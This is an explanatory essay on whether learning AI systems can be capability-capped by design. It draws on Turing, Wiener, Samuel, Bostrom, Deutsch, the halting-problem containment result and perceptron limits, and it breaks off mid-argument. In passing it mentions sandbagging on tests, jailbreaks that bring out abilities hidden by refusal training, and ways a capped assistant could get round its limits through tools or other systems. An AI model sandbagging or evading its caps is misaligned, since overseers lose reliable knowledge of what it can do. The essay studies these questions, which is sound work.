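# Capping the capabilities of learning AI systems by design

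## What it means to cap a system that learns

A capability cap is a limit that designers build into an AI system at the outset and that holds for everything the system can ever become able to do. The idea is simple for a machine that doesn't learn: a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display will never show a ninth digit, however many sums its owner does on it. A learning system is one whose ability at some task improves through experience, by whatever mechanism. It is much less clear that anyone can fix such a system's limit in advance, and some writers hold that only non-learning systems can be capped.

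A cap is attractive because it would rule out a danger in advance. If a system could never become able to do some dangerous thing, its owners would not need to know what goals it has or who is giving it instructions.

Suppose a company builds a chemistry assistant, a program that answers questions about reactions, solvents and laboratory procedure, and removes every text about explosives from the material the program learns from. Whether this caps the assistant's capabilities depends on what learning consists of in such a program, and on what it means for the program to be able to do something.

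### Training and use

The assistant is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each layer passes numbers to the next. Each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Together, the weights determine the network's output for a given input.

A language model learns by guessing what comes next in a text, an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Suppose the text is "sodium reacts with water to give hydrogen and sodium", and the next word is "hydroxide". For each of the network's weights, an algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given "hydroxide" a better score, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Because the same weights have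 to work for all the passages, a network trained on enough chemistry will usually complete the same sentence about potassium correctly too, even though nobody wrote down a rule about alkali metals.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of such a system into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, and may remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. This removal is usually called data filtering, and it caused the gap in the chemistry assistant. Pre-training, the guessing exercise, then runs over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the result on selected material, or reward the outputs they want and penalize the ones they don't. Refusals to answer certain questions usually come from this stage.

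During use, the developer usually keeps the weights frozen, so requests pass through the network without changing it. The network takes in the user's text and scores the possible next tokens. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model can draw only on its weights and the text it is given. The context window is the most text it can take in at once, and developers normally fix its size during training.

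A model with frozen weights can still learn from text in its context window. If a user pastes in a textbook chapter on explosives, the assistant may well answer questions from it. Researchers call this in-context learning. The chapter is gone when the conversation ends, unless the software keeps notes and puts them back into the window next time. The weights may also change after release. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model and connect it to databases of recent facts, and Bengio and colleagues explain that this avoids repeating the whole pre-training run.

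### What "capability" runs together

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The main difficulty is specifying the conditions, because the same frozen model tends to do better on hard problems when it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it may do better again with a search engine. A capability is therefore what a system can do at its best with the tools and time available to it.

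"When it tries" is an odd phrase to use of a program, so it needs some defense. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly this test: a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a language model may fail at a question in one wording and answer it in another, or fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can reason first, even though its ability is the same in each case.

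The word "reliably" matters too. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of printing any text, including a correct recipe for an explosive, but nobody would conclude that it can do chemistry. A cap therefore has to limit reliable success rather than guarantee that certain text will never appear, since random output could break that guarantee. How much reliability is enough depends on the case, and they add that for some harmful outputs even a single success may be too many.

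A system can succeed reliably because of its knowledge, its learning ability, or the tools somebody has attached to it. Knowledge is the facts and procedures the system already holds, and learning ability is how much new skill it gains from a given amount of experience. The chemistry assistant has no knowledge of explosives, but we can infer very little about its learning ability from the filtering.

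Two AI assistants built from the same filtered data could both score close to zero in a closed-book exam on explosives, yet differ greatly in how well they can learn the subject. If both are given the textbook chapter and retake the exam, the first, a small, weak model, still scores close to zero because it can't follow the reasoning from one page to the next. The second gets nearly everything right. The closed-book exam doesn't measure this ability to learn, which determines what each assistant might become capable of.

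Tools widen the gap further. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which is one or more models and other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. Developers also write scaffolding, extra software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue goals and act on the world. With web search, the chemistry assistant can look for the chapter itself, so a user no longer needs to paste it in.

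The boundary between a model and its equipment is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the bare function from tokens to scores and count everything around it as background conditions. For harder cases, they suggest that whatever stays the same in every evaluation can be counted as part of the model. This is sensible for comparing models, but capping a product requires more care, because a limit that testers establish for the bare function may fail as soon as an engineer adds a search engine.

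### Caps, access limits and refusals

Suppose the company had trained the assistant to decline questions about explosives instead of filtering. This would restrict the assistant's behavior but leave the knowledge in its weights, and users regularly find prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past such training. Harding and Sharadin treat a successful jailbreak as a clear case of an ability that was there all along. Training the assistant to refuse may be a useful safeguard, but it isn't a cap, because the assistant keeps the ability.

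*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a technical paper on transferring capabilities between models, makes a related distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model acquires only through explicit training. It counts a capability as present when a model's average performance over many similar questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so after small changes of wording. The refusing assistant has a latent capability with explosives, while the filtered assistant lacks that capability when its context window is empty.

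The filtered assistant with the textbook chapter in front of it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its capability seems latent because a prompt was enough to bring it out without training, but it also seems absent because much of the output was never in the weights. A cap on a learning system has to deal with this case.

An access limit restricts the information, tools or channels that a system can reach without changing its ability to learn. Examples include filtering the training data and running the assistant on a computer with no internet connection. The company in the example has therefore imposed an access limit but has not shown that it has capped anything. The limit lasts only while the system's surroundings stay the same, and a user with a textbook can lift it by supplying the missing material. An access limit would amount to a cap if nobody could ever supply that material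 and the assistant could not work it out from the rest of chemistry, but both conditions are hard to meet.

Caps also differ in how much they promise. Write P(*E*, *T*) for the best performance that a system reliably reaches at some task after experience *E* and with tools *T*. Let *E*₀ and *T*₀ be its experience and tools on the day of release, and let *c* be the highest level that its designers are willing to allow. Then a designer might claim any of the following:

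- Present performance stays within the limit: P(*E*₀, *T*₀) ≤ *c*.
- Performance that the system could reach by learning stays within the limit: P(*E*, *T*₀) ≤ *c* for every possible *E*.
- Performance in combination with other systems stays within the limit: P(*E*, *T*) ≤ *c* for every possible *E* and every possible *T*.

Each claim implies the one above it but not the one below it. An exam before release gives evidence only about present performance, and only a lower bound on it, since a better prompt might have produced a better score. A system may also perform below its abilities in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The claim about learning is the weakest that counts as a capability cap. No finite number of exams can establish it, because it covers experience that the system has not had yet. Only an argument based on how the system works could establish it.

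The claim about combinations is too strong. If *T* may include another AI system that already knows about explosives, the chemistry assistant can forward the question and return the answer, so no assistant that can send a message would meet the condition. The pocket calculator also fails the condition, because a patient person with pencil and paper can use it to multiply numbers far too long for its display. It is more useful to ask how much the capped system adds to what everybody else could do without it.

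Harding and Sharadin allow for this by separating what a model can do from what a user can do with it. A model that can't write malicious software might still enable inexperienced programmers to write some. The difference can be measured with an uplift study, which Bengio and colleagues describe as comparing people who do a task with the AI system to people who do it with, say, only the internet. For the chemistry assistant, the study would compare a person who has a library with a person who has a library and the assistant. An assistant with no knowledge of explosives could still help a good deal if it can explain each step of a paper that the user has found but not understood.

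### Bostrom on stunting

The question entered the AI safety literature largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed capping as "stunting" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He was writing about what he called the control problem, which is how to get a machine far more intelligent than the engineers who build it to serve their purposes. He sorted the possible answers into two families, capability control and motivation selection. EA Forum's *Capability control method* describes the first as restricting what an AI can do and the second as restricting what it wants to do. Stunting is a form of capability control, as are boxing (closing the system off from the outside world), incentive schemes, and tripwires, which are tests that trigger a shutdown when they detect something alarming.

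To stunt an AI is to limit its intellectual faculties or its information. Engineers might run it on slow hardware, give it little memory, or feed it data from one narrow field. John Danaher, who summarized the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), rightly remarked that the restriction on data seems to overlap with boxing. Slow hardware and a small memory affect how well the system thinks and learns. Restricting its data limits what it can access, but a powerful learner remains powerful under that limit.

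Bostrom had two worries about stunting. The first is that a system stunted too little may be clever enough to get around its limits, for instance by making itself more intelligent, while too much stunting would leave just another piece of ordinary software, safe enough but not very useful. There may be a level in between, but the designer would have to find it without knowing in advance where it is.

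His second worry was that a superintelligent system might not be safe even if it were given only facts about, say, peptide chemistry. A data set about peptides also contains traces of the people who collected it, their instruments and the state of their science. A strong enough reasoner might infer a great deal from these traces, or work out much from first principles with hardly any data. Bostrom had no experimental evidence for this argument, which concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, and how far it applies to weaker systems is an empirical question. He did think stunting could play a supporting role during development, for instance by slowing a system's progress while its makers test it.

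*Superintelligence 13*, a post from a 2014 online reading group on the book, describes a problem that no design can remove. Stunting holds back one system, but someone less careful may build another without the limit and overtake it. On this view, capability control is like a general slowdown of AI research, which gives people more time but solves nothing by itself. The post also raises the possibility that this is too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

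The dilemma also looks less severe when we consider that an AI will have many capabilities at different levels. A participant in the reading group asked whether that makes it easier or harder to stunt an AI by the right amount. At first glance, it seems easier. Hardly any customer of the chemistry assistant wants to know about explosives, so the company loses very little by leaving them out. Another participant proposed a blacklist of taboo subjects, including explosives, computing and genetics, and a monitor that would block any input or thought that touched one. He thought such a machine would "excel as service robot". Someone replied that the ban on programming languages might be impossible to carry out, because the ability to understand and analyze structure is probably an integral part of general intelligence.

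That reply seems to me to be right about more than programming.

Designers can leave out knowledge of a particular subject more easily than they can remove the ability to learn it. The chemistry assistant uses much the same skill to read a chapter on solvents as it would need to read one on explosives, and removing that skill would leave the company with a product of little use.

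## The argument that only a non-learning system can be capped

If the ability to learn has to stay in the product, designers might still hope to limit where the learning leads. A line of writers going back to the first computers gives reasons to doubt that they can. Put together, those reasons make an argument with three premises:

1. A learning system gains abilities from experience that its designers did not fix.
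2. To cap the system, the designers must know in advance what it could come to do.
3. For a general learner, they cannot know this.

The conclusion is that designers can cap only a non-learning system, one with a fixed program that carries nothing over from past use. On this view, they could cap the pocket calculator but not the chemistry assistant, however carefully the company chose the texts the assistant learned from.

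The conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. Premise 3 is about general learners, but the conclusion covers every system that learns, including a thermostat that adapts to a household's habits. Most of the argument's proponents had general learners in mind, so this gap may not have bothered them. It matters a good deal to a designer, because a designer can choose to build something less general.

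### Turing's child machine

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If this holds for all machines, designers can easily cap one by leaving out the orders they don't want it to follow. Turing (1950) thought her remark was fair on the evidence she had, but gave two reasons for not extending it to every machine.

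Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. He thought people who denied that machines could surprise us were assuming that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can know every line of a program and still have little idea what it will print. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from its outputs what it would return for a number they hadn't tried. Nothing in his description suggests that this program learned, so unpredictability isn't limited to learning systems.

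His other reason was that people might build a machine without telling it in detail what to do. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his own pace might write an adult mind in fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He thought it would be quicker to write a program like a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. The adult machine's abilities would depend on its lessons as well as its program, and Turing expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

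That is premise 1 and a good part of premise 3. But Turing added that the teacher might still be able to predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. He also raised a puzzle that counts against the argument, which is how a machine's rules of operation can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules never change and that learning alters only lesser, temporary rules, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the permanent rules would be the layout of the units and the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the temporary ones would be the weights. A designer who can't foresee the weights may still be able to show what the permanent rules allow.

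### Wiener, Samuel and a game of checkers

Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and he had a working example to cite.

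Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program from IBM. The simplest game-playing machines score each possible move with a weighted sum of factors, such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and play the move with the highest score. The weights are fixed. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review the record of past games and look for the weights that correspond best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, the checkers program was clearly better than its programmer. Wiener concluded that its maker no longer had completely effective control of it.

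He allowed that people can in principle understand the elements of any machine's behavior sooner or later. But he worried that this might happen long after the machine had finished its task, so nobody would know in time to turn it off. This difficulty in supervising a running machine makes a cap more attractive, since a cap would hold even if nobody could keep up with the machine.

The checkers program is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody can cap a learner. It came to play better than its designer, but its design still limited what it could learn. It could only adjust the weights on what Wiener himself described as a rigid list of factors, and two positions with the same value on every factor would get the same score whatever the weights. The design also had it use one strategy for the whole game, so it was clumsy at finishing off an opponent when the board was nearly empty. Wiener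 thought the machine could work out a separate policy for the endgame, but somebody would have to add that step to the program.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

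Samuel could take this side even though he wrote the program that was Wiener's main example, because the two men meant different things by "put in". Samuel had put in the rules for adjusting the weights, but not the weights themselves or the skill that came with them. Everything the program did followed from those rules and the games it played. His reply is mostly about intentions, which would not reassure anyone who worries about capabilities, since a machine with no will of its own can still be dangerous if it gives expert help to its operator. But his point does help the designer, because if everything a program does follows from its rules and experience, it may be possible to prove that some results never will.

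Samuel's 1981 comments concern an earlier paper in which Wiener was relaxed about computers because he thought they would always be severely limited. Wiener described their "spatial inferiority" to the brain and saw no early prospect of machines that would turn speech into writing or translate between languages without human help. Samuel pointed out that by 1981 large-scale chips had greatly narrowed the gap between computers and the brain. Wiener had mistaken the state of engineering in 1952 for a permanent limit, and anyone who relies on the weakness of current machines as a cap risks the same mistake.

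### Deutsch on minds that can explain

Turing wondered whether minds, like atomic piles, have a critical size. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were below the critical size and animal minds definitely were, and he asked whether a machine could be above it. He didn't claim that this was a convincing argument.

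The physicist David Deutsch has a similar but much bolder theory. He holds that any mind able to create explanations can, in principle, understand whatever any other mind can. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why he expected AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people, and he answered in two parts.

The first part concerns hardware. Deutsch argues that the brain is Turing-complete, which means that it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. Hardware can therefore limit a mind only through its speed and memory, and people can add to both. Even if love or mathematical insight needed a special piece of brain, Deutsch argues, an artificial device could replace that piece by computing the same output signals from the same input signals.

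The second part concerns software. Deutsch denies that there are concepts some explaining minds can never grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks extraterrestrials may understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch sees this as the special-hardware objection again and gives it the same answer.

If Deutsch is right, nobody can build a mind that creates explanations about solvents but could never create any about explosives. A machine would either have the full range or not be creative at all. In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin say that AI as a computer program is the opposite of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the mental range of a person), and that progress in AI isn't progress in AGI. Deutsch also objects to caps on moral grounds. He regards AGIs as people, so he considers restricting their thinking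 to be slavery. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues for leaving them free to make conjectures.

The hardware argument can't support a conclusion this strong. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch describes his own computer as a very good approximation to a universal machine, differing only in that its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. That computer could run the mind of a chemist if somebody had written one, but a calculator program running on it will never learn chemistry. A cap depends on which abilities a learner can reach from the program it starts with, and we can't infer that from the universality of the hardware.

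Deutsch guessed that someone could install a full human intellect in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons, although he thought doing so would be highly immoral. On his account, an ape has hardware good enough for quantum mechanics, but its mind will never learn it. Yet apes do learn, so they look like learning systems with a limit, even if evolution set that limit rather than a designer and nobody has proved where it is.

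Deutsch would probably answer that animal learning is not the creative kind. Patel asked him whether a cat shows a small, bounded form of creativity when it climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch said it doesn't. He noted that a wolf chasing a rabbit also runs through a pattern of trees it has never seen before, but it does so using a very sophisticated program in its genes, which would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He thought that telling a story about the wolf around a fire takes less sophisticated programming but is creative. Patel worried that if a cat can have bounded creativity, people might have it too. This worry seems fair, because Deutsch's argument about hardware doesn't rule out bounded creativity in people, and in his argument about software he assumes that creativity comes all at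 once.

Patel also asked about the 21 to 24 percent of Americans who scored at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey. Deutsch was sure that the low scores of so large a group must come from software, which for him includes culture and what people want badly enough to learn. Even if he is right, this does little to support premise 3, because a limit in a machine's software remains a limit until the software changes.

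A different objection comes from *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion. A universal Turing machine has infinite memory and people don't, so some theories may be too big for any human mind. A limit on memory would then also be a limit on what people can understand. Deutsch accepts that memory is finite but says that we can always add more. For a machine deliberately kept small, that reply depends on whether anyone will add memory. He also grants that nobody could solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe. So a designer could still limit a system's speed and memory even if Deutsch were right about everything else.

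### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents a theorem, whereas Deutsch offers a theory of minds. The theorem is meant to show that no program can always determine whether a superintelligent machine will harm people.

The argument begins with the halting problem. Some programs finish, and others run forever, for instance because they are stuck in a loop. In the 1930s Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Many individual programs are still easy to judge.

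Alfonseca and colleagues represent a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives data *D* about the world and acts on the world according to its output. They assume that *R* can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and that *D* includes every input such a program might have. They also assume that the language of *R* contains at least one command, HarmHumans(), that harms people and finishes in a finite time. Containing the machine means stopping it when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. Its owners therefore need a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always returns a correct yes or no on whether *R* would do harm when given *D*.

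Suppose that somebody has written the checker. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, with no connection to the outside world.
2. Run HarmHumans().

*T* can't hurt anyone from inside its isolation, so HaltHarm does harm only if it gets to step 2, and it gets there only if *T* finishes. In symbols:

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = yes if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

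The owners could now find out whether any given program halts by running their checker on the matching HaltHarm. Turing and Church proved that no method can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

The same paper has a second result, about recognizing superintelligence. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general method can decide whether a program has a given nontrivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. One example is whether two programs halt on exactly the same inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues treat "display superintelligence" as another, and conclude that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This result is closer to the problem of capping than the first, because it is about ability. If someone could define "able to design an explosive" precisely in terms of inputs and outputs, Rice's theorem would rule out a test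 that always detects that ability in any program.

The theorem applies only to what a program computes, though, not to how it is written. A simple checker can count the lines in a program or confirm that it contains no loops.

### Why a designer has an easier task

Designers don't have to judge every possible program, because they choose which one to build. Suppose they rewrite HaltHarm so that *T* gets at most a million steps, and HarmHumans() runs only if *T* finishes on its own within that limit. A checker can then run *T* in isolation for up to a million steps to see whether it finishes, so the restriction makes the problem decidable. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, relies on restrictions like this, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling.

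The paper also uses busy beavers to show that a problem can be unsolvable in general but solvable in particular cases. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among all halting machines with the same number of internal states. For any given number of states, some algorithm can identify the busy beavers, but no single algorithm works for every number, and the algorithms must become more complicated without limit as the number grows. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had exact answers for machines with up to four states, and in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge solved the five-state case. The six-state case is much harder, as one such machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it halts. Even a tiny program can therefore be far too hard to analyze in practice, so designers who want a proof have to choose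 a program that makes the proof easy.

The definition of containment is also stricter than most owners would need, because it requires the checker to let every harmless program run as well as stop every harmful one. An owner who can tolerate false alarms could block every program that nobody has proved harmless, though such a checker might block nearly everything useful. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but their proof doesn't show that any of the errors must be dangerous.

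The proof doesn't involve learning. HaltHarm is a fixed program and can be a non-learning system. If the theorem showed that learning systems can't have caps, it would show the same about any non-learning system that can run arbitrary programs. The theorem depends on whether a program can run any other program. The proof also assumes that HarmHumans() exists, so it concerns whether a machine will use a dangerous ability it already has, whereas a cap is meant to prevent the machine from getting one.

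Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate and reject the reply about restricted programs. They say a superintelligent machine will have powerful sensors, a Turing-complete programming language and the state of the world as its input, and that this seems unavoidable if it is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may well be right about such a machine, but this is a judgment about what useful machines need, and the theorem doesn't establish it. It is essentially Bostrom's dilemma about stunting, that a machine restricted enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth having. A chemistry assistant doesn't have to solve such broad problems, so a company might accept restrictions on it that would be impractical for a superintelligence.

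### How the premises fare

Premise 1, that a learning system gains abilities its designers did not fix, is true, but designers can still fix the range of what the system could learn. Samuel's checkers program learned its own weights, but Samuel fixed the list of factors they applied to.

Premise 2, that a cap requires knowing in advance what the system could come to do, is false as it stands. Nobody could predict the replies of Turing's program in Manchester, but anyone who knew how it worked could be certain that it would never reply with a sonnet. Turing also gave a limit of this kind for a machine that learns. If a teacher can communicate with the pupil only through rewards and punishments, the information that gets through can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. After a thousand of them, a pupil that otherwise works in a fixed way can be in one of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions.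 We can know this limit without listing the conditions, which nobody could do.

But the same example shows that a limit may be of little use. Knowing how many conditions the pupil could be in doesn't help us determine whether the pupil knows how to make a bomb in any of them. A better premise would be that designers must be able to *show* that nothing the system could come to do exceeds the limit, or, in the notation of the previous section, that P(*E*, *T*₀) ≤ *c* for every possible experience *E*. For this they need a reliable connection between something they control, such as the size of the program, and the ability they are afraid of. The connection is obvious when the limit is the number of digits on a display. It is much harder to establish when the limit is "no real help with explosives", because that ability is difficult even to define exactly enough to prove anything about it.

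Premise 3, that designers can't know what a general learner could come to do, depends on what "general" means. If it means only that the hardware can run any program, an ordinary laptop is general, but the premise is false for a laptop whose only program is a calculator.

"General" might instead mean that the learner can improve itself without limit. The premise is then close to true by definition, and the question is whether such learners are possible. *Self-improving AI* (Hall 2007) collected arguments on both sides. One argument against is that animals learn, but the concepts they can form are clearly limited. Another is that programs meant to keep improving, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, had all stopped making progress. A third is that a stronger inductive bias, or built-in tendency to favor some conclusions over others, makes learning faster but narrows what the system can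 learn. Any learner quick enough to be useful would therefore have to be limited.

On the other side, Hall cited Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that finds every regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing appears to prevent better and better approximations. An argument from science impressed him most. Individual scientists have poor memories and die, but the scientific community seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers could build a machine as intelligent as a person, they could build one that imitates the whole community. He concluded that learning without limit is possible, although he suspected that the average human mind falls just short of it.

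None of these arguments settles whether a learning system can be capped. The argument from inductive bias implies that every practical learner will be bad at something, but a designer needs it to be bad at the dangerous things. The argument from past failures is weaker now that language models learn a great many subjects from one body of text, though this is still far from improving without limit. The argument from science is the strongest, but scientists also build instruments, run experiments and work with many colleagues. It suggests what a learner might achieve under those conditions, and a machine with fixed tools may not get as far.

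A learner can also be general in a looser sense, if it picks up many subjects that nobody chose individually, as the chemistry assistant does. In this sense premise 3 is a claim about what designers currently know, and it could stop being true. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* disputes that training a system for one narrow purpose is safer, on the ground that "each narrow task contains the general task". Its example is a smart elevator with a microphone and a speaker, trained only to get people to the right floor. The argument is partly right, because an elevator that always got requests like "the floor the dentist moved to after the flood" right would have to understand a good deal about the world. But an elevator that recognizes a few dozen words would satisfy nearly everybody, and its training might never take it further, while one with buttons doesn't need to understand requests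 at all.

So the general argument fails, but several narrower claims survive it:

- No test can take any program whatever and always determine what it is able to do. This much is a theorem. Designers who want a guarantee have to build the system so that they can prove something about it, and it remains to be seen whether any learner that allows such a proof is also useful.
- For a learner that picks up many subjects, designers can't yet deduce its future abilities from its design. They may still be able to limit it through its computing power or its information, and experiments can show how far such limits reduce what it learns.
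- If Deutsch is right, a machine that can create explanations will get round a ban on any one subject, given enough time and memory. This predicts that a sufficiently able system will work out much of what its makers withheld, which researchers can check by withholding something harmless.
- Stopping the learning is not enough by itself. A fixed program that can carry out new instructions may do things that its designers never thought of, and a language model with frozen weights could be a program of this kind.

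## Limits set by the form of the learner

Permanent limits on a learner's abilities are easiest to prove when the learner is very simple. The single-layer perceptron, one of the earliest learning machines, has only one calculating unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

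### A task that no perceptron can learn

Suppose a laboratory wants a perceptron to warn when a beaker of water needs neutralizing. A student may have added a measure of acid, a measure of alkali of the same strength, both, or neither. Let *x* be 1 if the student added acid and 0 if not, and let *y* be the same for alkali. Acid and alkali together cancel out, so the perceptron should output 1 when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

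Call the two weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*, so that the perceptron outputs 1 when *ax* + *by* > *t*. To get every case right, it needs numbers that meet four conditions:

- With neither chemical, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With acid alone, the output should be 1, so *a* > *t*.
- With alkali alone, the output should be 1, so *b* > *t*.
- With both, the output should be 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

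Since *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. And 2*t* is at least *t*, because *t* isn't negative. So *a* + *b* is greater than *t*, which contradicts the condition for both chemicals, and therefore no such numbers exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how the perceptron is trained, so it holds for any data and any method of adjusting the weights. A perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance with *a* = *b* = 1 and *t* = 0. If the four cases are equally common, its accuracy will never exceed 75 percent, however many examples it sees. In the notation used earlier, P(*E*, *T*₀) ≤ 3/4 for every possible experience *E*. A system that learns can therefore have a capability cap.

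Now give the perceptron one more input, the product *xy*, which is 1 only when both chemicals went in. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0, it gets everything right:

| Added to the beaker | *x* | *y* | *xy* | *x* + *y* − 2*xy* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alkali | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

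The learner works as before, with only a device that multiplies two numbers attached. That device can't do the task by itself either, since it would raise the alarm only when the beaker was neutral because it held both chemicals. The cap on the perceptron failed once the multiplier was added, even though examining the two parts separately would have shown that neither could do the task.

### Hypothesis classes and their price

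A learner's hypothesis class is the set of input-output rules it could learn from any data. Two inputs that are each 0 or 1 allow 16 rules, because each of the four input combinations can have an output of 0 or 1. The perceptron's class contains all of these except exclusive-or and its opposite. If the product of the two inputs is added as a third input, the class contains all 16. Training picks a rule from the class but can't add one to it. Samuel's checkers program was limited in this way by its fixed list of factors.

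The usual measure of a class's flexibility is its VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which the class has a rule to match each possible labeling of the examples as 0 or 1. The class can fit such a set perfectly even when the labels are random. For a perceptron with two inputs that can be any numbers, the VC dimension is 3. The perceptron draws a straight line across a plane and outputs 1 on one side of it. A line can separate three points in all eight ways if they form a triangle, but for any four points at least one labeling is impossible. When the points are the corners of a square, exclusive-or is one of the impossible labelings.

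A learner needs fewer examples if its class of rules has a low VC dimension. Such a class can't fit every pattern, so a rule that fits the examples is less likely to do so by luck. The drawback is approximation error, which is the error of the best rule in the class. A learner usually also has some estimation error, because it has seen too few examples to find the best rule. More data reduces estimation error but not approximation error, which is 25 percent in the beaker task.

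VC dimension doesn't help a designer ensure that this permanent error falls on the dangerous tasks rather than the ones customers pay for, because it measures how flexible a class of rules is, and the designer needs to know which rules the class contains. A class with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, the lowest possible, even if that rule takes a list of household products and returns a working recipe for an explosive.

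We can list every function that a perceptron with two binary inputs can and cannot learn. *An AI Learning Hierarchy*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, ranks machines by which tasks they can learn in a reasonable time and attributes the differences to their structure. At the bottom are devices such as an FM radio, which locks on to a station but never learns to do anything new. Artificial neural networks rank higher because a large enough network, trained on enough examples, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The mathematics guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may fail to find them. Still, limits like the perceptron's tend to disappear as engineers add units. For example, a perceptron can compute exclusive-or if it is given one extra unit that detects when both inputs are on. A network of a given size can still represent only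 a limited class of functions, but nobody knows how to describe in useful terms which functions a very large network cannot represent.

### Predictors with short programs

A designer could also limit the length of the learner's program and leave its form open. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a theorem relevant to such a limit. Legg's predictors read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each digit before they see it. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

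For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence that defeats it completely. Ask *p* for its first guess and write down the opposite digit. Show *p* that digit, ask for the next guess, write down the opposite again, and so on forever. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a few instructions for flipping digits, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a small constant. Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*. It can't learn the one that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*. Therefore:

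K(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

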